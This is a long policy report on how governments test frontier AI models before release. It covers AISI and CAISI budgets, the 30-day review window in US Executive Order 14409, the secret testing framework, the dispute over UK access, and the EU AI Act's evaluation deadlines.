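AISI's total in the table is a count of models, as DSIT reported in its accounts for 2025/26, while CAISI's is a count of evaluations, and one model can have several. A brief test of a public model and months of work on an unreleased one might also each count once. The table therefore does not show that CAISI gets more done for its money. AISI also spends part of its budget on research, so dividing the budget by the number of models would exaggerate the cost of testing each one.

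AISI's planned budget is meant to maintain its current operations, but those operations are getting more expensive. The plan dates from October 2025, before AISI published its findings on larger token budgets and before the July incident. It also does not rise with inflation after 2026/27. Unless the government adds money, AISI will have to cut something else or get help from developers to pay for longer runs, new simulated networks and live monitoring.

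The published figures do not make clear who pays for the models' computing time. DSIT's budget has a single line for AISI, with no separate amount for tokens, and the memorandum with Google DeepMind creates no financial commitments. Anthropic promised computing power for government tests when it restored access to Fable 5, so developers may bear at least some of the cost. This would let a small institute run longer tests, but it would also give a company some control over how thoroughly evaluators could test its model. If governments pay, they can set the token limit themselves, but $10 million a year would cover few of the longest tests.

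For now, the larger expense is probably staff. AISI can pay staff other than its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, and The New York Times reported that many had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. Paying fifty people $195,000 each would use almost all of CAISI's budget, leaving little for computing time or secure office space. CAISI can save money by drawing on experts from other agencies, but they have other duties and may not be free when a developer offers a model at short notice.

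CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press, although Representative Khanna's letter to the Commerce Secretary referred to two ousted directors. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director. AISI also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, in May 2026. An acting leader can keep tests running, but may find it harder to recruit specialists or commit money to an exercise that takes months to build. CAISI has also lost other staff, and when experienced testers leave, their replacements need training before they can review a difficult model quickly.

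## What does the 30-day window in the 2026 US executive order do?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the US government certain unreleased models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected organisations called trusted partners. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days. The administration has kept the detailed rules secret, and outsiders know about them only from press reports and a lawsuit.

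### What section 3 provides

The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design the scheme, in consultation with other officials, including the director of NIST. The scheme works in four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, which measures how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold on it.
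2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one that reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
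4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Section 2 suggests who the intended users are, since it provides for access to covered models, where appropriate, for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It was unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

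Another clause bars the use of section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The government's access is also subject to confidentiality, security and intellectual property requirements, which give developers some protection. But the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue under the order, though it might be able to sue under a separate contract.

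### When the 30 days begin and end

The example below assumes that the government uses all 30 days and that trusted partners then have the model for 13 days, the length of OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6.

| Stage | Example date | Who can use the model | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA decides whether the model is covered | August | Developer, perhaps government testers | None |
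| Government access begins | 1 September | Developer and government | Up to 30 days |
| Release to trusted partners | 1 October | Trusted partners as well | None |
| Public release | 14 October | Everyone | None |

The public gets this model 43 days after the government does. Many news reports left out the stage in between, when trusted partners have access. O'Brien, for the Associated Press, described vetting "for up to a month before their public release", which would be accurate only if the developer skipped this stage or released the model to partners and the public at the same time.

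The government might also need much less than 30 days, since the order sets no minimum. The order doesn't provide for an extension either, so if officials have not finished by the planned release to partners, the developer can legally go ahead. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, so a developer that waits for an answer before offering access could lose time before the 30 days start.

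In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden suggests to clients that developers consider whether to allow for a possible delay of up to 30 days in their release schedules.

### How 90 days became 30

In May 2026 the White House was working on a version of the order that allowed up to 90 days of review before launch, according to CNN's *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). Some AI companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Both numbers came from unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, but the version that Trump was about to sign already ruled out mandatory licensing.

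Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off that day, saying that the order "could've been a blocker". David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" in March, had reportedly called him that morning. Sacks warned that the measure would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP story in Gulf News. The night before, Sacks had also raised the concern that a later government could make the voluntary review mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against the order too. Musk denied it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards.

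The order Trump signed 12 days later was almost identical, except that it cut the window from 90 days to 30, according to LaCasse in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. AFP called the 30-day window a compromise in TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*. It is also close to the position LaCasse, citing Politico, attributes to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly wanted tighter restrictions, and Sacks fewer.

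The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. Press reports described the draft's 90 days as running up to public release. If they were right, a developer could now give the government 30 days and trusted partners another 60, and the public would wait as long as under the draft. But reporters described the final order's 30 days in the same loose way, so the draft may have counted its 90 days from the same point as the order.

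### The case for 14, 30 or 90 days

The argument for 90 days was mainly about defence. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* explains that this period would give the Pentagon time to examine a model, secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws the model might expose. An agency that learns on day 10 that a model can break into a common type of server still has to get the servers repaired, which can take large organisations weeks.

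Neither CNN nor AFP gave the companies' reasons for preferring 14 days, but Sacks's warning about China applies more strongly to a longer window. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can do was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 7% in 14 days, 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90 days. A model held back for three months could therefore face much stronger competition at launch, and the government's findings about it would matter less.

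No official has published a technical reason for 30 days. A White House spokeswoman, quoted by LaCasse, said only that the order balanced innovation and security. AISI's 2024 testing plan gives a rough guide to how much testing fits in 30 days. By its estimates, 14 days would cover the automated tests, and 30 days would probably cover the manual ones too. The full programme, with outside experts, might need most of 90 days, particularly if the developer had to fix a problem and resubmit the model. AISI's plan covered several kinds of risk, so a review limited to cyber capability could be faster.

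A 30-day limit is reasonable for a first look at a model but short for a difficult case. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says one possible gap in the scheme is that the review may be too short to identify the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmark will get. With more staff or computers, evaluators could get more done in the same 30 days.

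The leading developers accepted the order. Anthropic called it an important step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety campaign group the Future of Life Institute, also welcomed it but told AFP that a voluntary scheme was not enough. He wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models, which it would need no matter how long it had to test them.

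### What is known of the August 2026 framework

The order left the details to a separate framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials briefed a group of companies on the framework and said they would not publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

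Axios has the fullest account of the contents, based on people briefed on the meetings:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are outside the scheme.
- During the 30 days, employees have limited access to the model.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
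- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes it more likely that the government tests what the public will get, but any problem during such a late review is also more likely to delay the launch.

The restriction on employees could affect timing more than the 30-day limit does. Axios did not specify whose employees it meant, but Nolan takes the restriction to apply to the developer's own staff. That would address a long-standing worry that companies use powerful models internally before anyone outside has checked them. If the developer's engineers cannot use the model freely, they may have to postpone some of their own tests and repairs until the government has finished. The review would then add to the total time instead of running alongside the company's work. However,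 Axios described access as limited, so some staff may be able to continue.

The reported definition may also be broader than the order's. Section 3 bases designation on cyber capability alone, whereas "national security risks" could include help with biological or chemical weapons. Without the text, nobody outside the scheme can tell whether officials have widened the definition or whether the phrase just summarises the cyber threshold.

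### The refused information request and evidence of use

In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public ask for federal records. It asked for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews, and it sued four federal bodies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first sent 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

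On 30 October the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its list of withheld records, which cover 30 records totalling 60 pages. The records include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. The government gave national security as one of its grounds for withholding the framework. That is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August, that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would broadcast them.

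The other 28 records are the best public evidence that the government is using the scheme. They are emails, and one letter from the Commerce Department, telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework and were still approving them six weeks afterwards. The day after the first record, OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6 and the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. The record may concern either model, but the list doesn't name any models.

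OpenAI has confirmed one review. Altman said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. CBS also reported that companies don't have to disclose whether they take part or the results of the reviews. The dates of Astra's review are not public. The evidence shows that the scheme is operating, but not whether any review has taken the full 30 days.

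### Secret thresholds and uninformed developers

Both left and right have objected to the secrecy, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Homeland Security News Wire) argues that outside evaluation is useful because it gives the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If the criteria and results are secret, people have to trust the officials as well as the company, and they cannot tell whether a company passed because its model was safe or because it had connections in government.

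Tech Policy Press proposes that the government keep its tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to judge whether to expect a review. The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to a general description of which models qualify. A public screen would be less exact than the classified threshold, but a company could use it months before launch.

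Smaller developers would benefit most from such a screen. Companies that officials did not brief may stay out of the scheme because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The administration told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three leading developers. Many smaller companies have no model powerful enough to qualify, but one whose next model might reach the threshold needs to know whether it will before setting a release date.

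The review excludes open models. This could help their developers catch up, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also applies to the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are among those that concern Washington most, though a voluntary American review probably would not have reached these Chinese companies anyway.

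### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to find the mistake. The order's wording is less clear than this criticism suggests. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director just after mentioning the threshold, so the phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging individual models or both. The director must consult other officials, but none of them has a veto.

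The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money, so they have no stake in whether a model qualifies. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already gives them contracts, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

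The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and skilled staff. How much of the 30 days the assessors used would depend on their task. Checking the benchmark before any model arrived would use none of them. If the assessors reviewed every model after the NSA had tested it, and each review took five days, the NSA would have 25 days for its own tests. Checking the benchmark in advance and reviewing only borderline models would keep most of the benefit and take less time.

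The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. An organisation refused early access has no standard by which to challenge the decision, a problem that outside assessors cannot solve but published criteria would help with.

### Pressure behind a voluntary scheme

Many critics doubt that developers can really refuse to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the government's role in choosing partners could let it punish companies it is in conflict with.

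The order invokes no statute, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to turn it into a permit system without one. But the government has other powers, and ten days after Trump signed the order it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order's clause against licensing did not protect Anthropic, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3.

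The Fable 5 case is evidence of pressure, but not of punishment for refusing a review, because Anthropic had let the government test the model's safeguards before launch. If anything, the case shows that a developer can cooperate and still lose access to its market. OpenAI then staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, before the framework existed. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, describing decisions in this period as coming from an "almost vibes-based system". A written framework could reduce that uncertainty for the companies that have seen it. It would reassure them more if it limited export controls after a completed review, but nothing in the order does this.

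### Delay for cyber defenders

The window also delays access for the people it is meant to help. A hospital's security team that would have received a model on 1 September might have to wait until 1 October because the government has it first. OpenAI made a similar objection about defenders when it limited GPT-5.6. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, warns more broadly that restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models.

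Supporters of early access reply that criminals do not have the model during those 30 days either, and that the government can use the time to fix the most dangerous flaws. Google's Kent Walker told AFP that the order would ensure defenders got the tools they need. Which side is right depends largely on what attackers already have. A month's delay does defenders little harm if no comparable model is available elsewhere, but if attackers can already download one that is nearly as capable, each day of exclusive government access leaves hospitals and banks at a disadvantage. Officials could reduce the harm by releasing a model to some trusted partners as soon as its first tests are finished, since 30 days is the maximum.

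### How the scheme relates to CAISI's agreements

The order did not replace CAISI's agreements with developers. It mentions NIST, to which CAISI belongs, only as a body to consult, and it does not mention CAISI by name. The two arrangements overlap but differ in several ways:

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead body | CAISI | NSA director for designation; several officials for the review, according to Axios |
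| Models | New models from the companies that signed | Closed models that meet a classified threshold |
| Main risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber, and perhaps other national security risks |
| Published time limit | None | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Choice of early users | No published role for government | Developer and government choose together |

In practice, the same tests may serve both. Before the August briefing, companies expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CAISI also reportedly did the testing that mattered most to the release of GPT-5.6. Sharing results would save developers time because the NSA and CAISI would not both have to run the same cyber tests.

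The 30-day maximum does not clearly limit CAISI's work. A developer could give CAISI an early checkpoint in July under its agreement with the agency, then start the 30-day window in September with a near-final version. The government would then have had access to some version of the model for about three months before any trusted partner did.

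## What happens when more than one government wants to test a model?

Two governments that want to test the same unreleased model can test it together, test it separately at the same time, or take turns. Executive Order 14409 lets American officials have a covered model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it, but Britain's AISI also expects to test the leading American models before release. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test first.

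### Joint, parallel and sequential testing

In joint testing, governments plan the work together, divide the tests between them and discuss the results. In parallel testing, each government runs its own evaluation over the same period. In sequential testing, one government finishes before the next begins. A review can combine joint and parallel testing, as CAISI and AISI did in 2024.

Suppose that the US wants 30 days with a model and the UK wants 10. In parallel, the two reviews take 30 days. In sequence, they take 40. If the UK gets the model *h* days after the US, then:

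total time = max(30, *h* + 10)

Britain could therefore start up to 20 days after the US without lengthening the process, so giving American agencies exclusive access first adds time only if it lasts longer than that. The difference between testing in sequence and in parallel grows with the number of governments. If three more countries each wanted 10 days, the reviews would take 70 days in sequence but still only 30 in parallel.

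The effect on the release date depends on the developer's schedule. A developer with 45 days between a near-final model and its launch could complete either the parallel or the sequential reviews without delay. With 35 days, only the sequential reviews would delay the launch, by five days.

Joint testing could be faster still. Suppose six of Britain's 10 days would repeat tests that the US is also running. Doing those tests only once would reduce the total from 40 days of work to 34, and two teams could finish in 17 days if they split the work equally. This is a best case because it assumes that either team can run any test, and British staff could not run the NSA's classified benchmark unless the US shared it.

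| | Time in the example | Duplicated work | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 17 days at best | Least | Each government reveals some of its methods | Weakest, because a shared mistake affects both |
| Parallel | 30 days | Most | Each government can keep its tests to itself | Strongest |
| Sequential | 40 days | Less if the first government passes on its results | The first government decides what to pass on | The second can reach its own view, but only once it has the model |

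Running the same test twice costs little. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about $50 worth of tokens to solve AISI's hardest cyber exercise, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Building such an exercise takes far more work than running it, so governments would save much more by sharing their test environments than by dividing up the runs. Parallel reviews also strain the developer, whose engineers have to set up access and answer questions for two teams at once.

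Some duplication is useful. If each government has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they use the same flawed test, that chance could be as high as 30%. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. This makes their results easier to compare, but a fault in Inspect could affect all of them.

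The advantage of sequential testing is that if the first government finds a fault and the developer repairs it, the second government tests the repaired version, which is closer to what the public will get. In parallel testing, both governments may have to retest the model after a repair.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the US-first request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a limited set of approved organisations, all American. AISI did not get to test it first. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing two days after Mythos 5.1.

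AISI could still test Anthropic's widely available Fable 5.1. It has the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. But those tests would mostly show how well the safeguards work and reveal less about what the model can do without them.

Early coverage, such as *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), presented the omission as Anthropic's decision. The Financial Times quoted a British government source who said national security officials feared it was the start of a trend. According to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary by Minval Politika, some officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but had no confirmation.

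On 24 September, Politico reported that Sean Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were an unnamed senior administration official and another person who knew about the matter, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company has publicly confirmed the request.

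The table shows each party's position in September, as reported in Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access; declined to comment on the request |
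| OpenAI | Declined to comment |
| White House | Did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg; the unnamed official said the US wanted to test new models and secure its own systems before partners got them, "because they're American companies" |
| AISI | Director Henry de Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model, but said it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models |
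| British government | Said AISI continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic |

The American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", but Bloomberg described it as a change. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the June executive order already put the US first, which gives the official's version some support. OpenAI had submitted Astra for American review, so AISI may have tested it second.

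A rule about who tests first does not fully explain why AISI apparently still did not have Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks after launch, when American organisations were already using it. The official's other reason, that the US wanted time to secure its own systems, explains the delay better, because repairs can take much longer than tests. But Britain could make the same argument about its own systems, so this reason does not settle which government should go first.

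LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the American request led Anthropic to withhold the model. This is likely but unconfirmed. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it may have come after the launch. The best evidence for a link is Anthropic's remark that it was coordinating wider access with the US government. After the June export controls, the company also had reason to be careful about foreign users.

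No legal order is publicly known, though some press accounts call the request a ban or an order. According to enikos.gr's summary of the Politico story, the companies had to either withhold models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers or risk displeasing the White House.

### The October reversal and what followed

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the reversal also covered Google DeepMind's models and followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

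Narayan confirmed the outcome publicly the next day, saying Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation. His remarks appear in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

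Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the US restored access after 17 days. That is also the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the figure probably reflects the dates of the press reports rather than the length of the interruption. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 for at least the first 40 days after its launch, unless Anthropic provided the model before the reversal.

OpenAI appears to have resumed giving AISI early access, or never stopped. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in about mid-November and has said that AISI tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber. AISI published its findings on 1 December and plans to repeat the exercise on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Those models may already be on the market.

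There is no similar public evidence for Anthropic, and it is unknown whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models some time after its stock market debut on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So it may be a while before an Anthropic launch shows whether the old arrangement is back.

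The reversal also may not have put the two governments on an equal footing. According to the reports, AISI can have models before release, but the US could still get them 30 days earlier. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether this happens. In January 2026, Narayan declined to tell Parliament whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He answered that the government did not give "a running commentary on models being tested", as quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

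### What the institutes share

The US–UK partnership of April 2024 was supposed to make this kind of dispute less likely. AISI describes it as an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange experts between the two institutes. But the developers hold the models, so the agreement is of little use if the White House asks a developer to wait.

The partnership has worked better when neither government had a special claim to the model. For example, the two governments jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 two months before the dispute became public.

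The wider international network is looser. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 10 other countries with institutes like AISI, and governments agreed in 2024 to link such institutes in a network. AISI also announced a research collaboration with Inria, a French national computing institute, in February 2024. AISI says it agreed with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to work on best practices in evaluation and share research findings.

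AISI's short descriptions of these partnerships do not mention accepting another institute's test results in place of its own. Sharing findings does not give a partner access to the tested model. Like AISI, an institute in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore or South Korea would need the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. A developer's agreement with one of these governments provides that consent only if it includes access before release. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI do not guarantee such access.

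Countries without such access may soon be able to rely on Britain's. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He did not say whether this included results from unreleased models, which developers may have given to AISI in confidence.

### Should governments accept each other's results?

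Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's evaluation instead of repeating it. In the example above, if Britain accepted the American results, the sequential process would fall from 40 days to 30. The parallel process would still take 30 days, but AISI's staff could spend their 10 days on something else. Fewer people would also handle the unreleased model, which would reduce the risk of leaks. Small countries would gain most, because they could use the results without recruiting scarce specialists or persuading a developer to work with them.

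One obstacle to governments recognising each other's results is that these evaluations do not yet produce a certificate, which one government could accept from another if both agreed on what counts as a pass. Britain, for example, would also need to know that the American results were for the version about to go on sale, with the same safeguards.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a foreign government can't judge the quality of a test it isn't allowed to see. The American cyber benchmark is classified, so British ministers might have to trust a short private summary from an agency whose independence critics already question. American officials might have similar doubts about results from a country that wants to host a global agreement on AI.

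Governments also want to know different things. Narayan said that two British pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. He would not learn from an American test how a new model performs against those systems. Early access helps each government protect its own networks, so a government that gave up testing would lose that help as well as its own assessment of the model.

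Burnham wants a "single set of global principles and standards", but Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. A paper on the June export controls, publicised by the University of Surrey, recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would protect AISI's access better than developers' goodwill does, but the US would have to give up some control over when its allies see American models.

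Partial recognition would be easier to agree on. Governments could accept each other's results on standard, unclassified tests if they also received the records of what the model did. They could keep their own tests for classified subjects and national systems. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If those standards specify how to choose a checkpoint, set a token limit and report failed attempts, a second government could check an evaluation without repeating it.

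## Where the law requires evaluation, what time limits does it set?

A law on frontier models can require a developer to notify a government that a model exists, run its own evaluations, let outside evaluators test the model, or wait for official approval before release. The EU, the UK and the US have no general rule that frontier models need approval. China comes closest, but its officials mostly check the content of a chatbot's answers rather than whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

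Most of the time limits therefore apply to notices and reports, not to government tests.

| Jurisdiction | Duty | Time limit | Evaluator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Two weeks | None | Fine |
| EU | Evaluate the model and report on it | Before release; under the Code, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
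| EU | Give the Commission access on request | Set case by case | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Same maximum fine |
| China | Assess and register generative AI services for the public | 30 working days for one part of the process | Provider, then the internet regulator | Warning, correction order or suspension |
| UK | None | None | AISI, by agreement | None |
| US (federal) | None | None in statute | CAISI and other agencies, by agreement | None |
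| California | Publish a report on a new model | By release | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | 72 hours for incidents | Developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### EU deadlines before release

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this deadline can fall months before release.

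A developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can designate a model that no developer has notified it about. After such a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. The Act doesn't require the developer to delay releasing the model after notifying the Commission.

Most of the other deadlines come from a Code of Practice that the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign it still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

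The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires two main documents. A framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risks in general, and a Model Report covers one model, including its test results and the company's reasons for releasing it.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that a model in training will pass the threshold. The developer notifies the Commission on the last day allowed and plans to release the model on 1 June.

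| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will qualify | 15 March |
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification and at least two weeks before release | 12 April |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirming it | About 19 April |
| Finish the full risk assessment | Before release | 1 June |
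| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 1 June |
| Give it a delayed Model Report, if allowed | 15 business days after release | About 22 June |

The AI Office could therefore receive the test results on the day the model is released. It would receive the framework earlier, but the framework doesn't show how the new model performed. If a developer confirmed its framework only two weeks before release and took all five business days to send it, the Office would have about a week to read it before release.

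A developer can send the full Model Report late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The developer must also provide an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any important changes to the risks. This exception lets the developer release the model on schedule before finishing the full report, but it must still complete its risk assessment before release.

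The EU could also learn about American reviews from the reports. A company's framework must describe whether and how government input affects its decisions to develop or release models. But the Code allows a company to redact its Model Report where national security law requires it. An American developer might therefore have to withhold results from a classified US test, even if they influenced the release.

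After launch, a developer must normally update the Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier safety case, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. A company that updates its models often could spend more time on these assessments than on the original notification.

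Signatories also have to report serious incidents, within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days if it contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines help officials respond to harm, but they don't provide time to test a model before launch.

### Outside evaluators and the 20 business days

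Under the Code, developers must normally have independent outsiders test a model with systemic risk as well as testing it themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, describing the use of outside experts for very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, and its preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", but the detailed requirement for outside testing is in the Code.

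The Code says evaluation teams need enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most systemic risks and methods. The same guidance applies to outside evaluators. Twenty business days is four weeks, nearly all of the 30-day maximum in the US executive order.

But the 20 days are not a statutory minimum or a waiting period. A developer could give evaluators less time for a familiar test, or more for a new method, and still argue that the time was appropriate. Evaluators can also run their tests while the company runs its own, so their work need not delay the launch.

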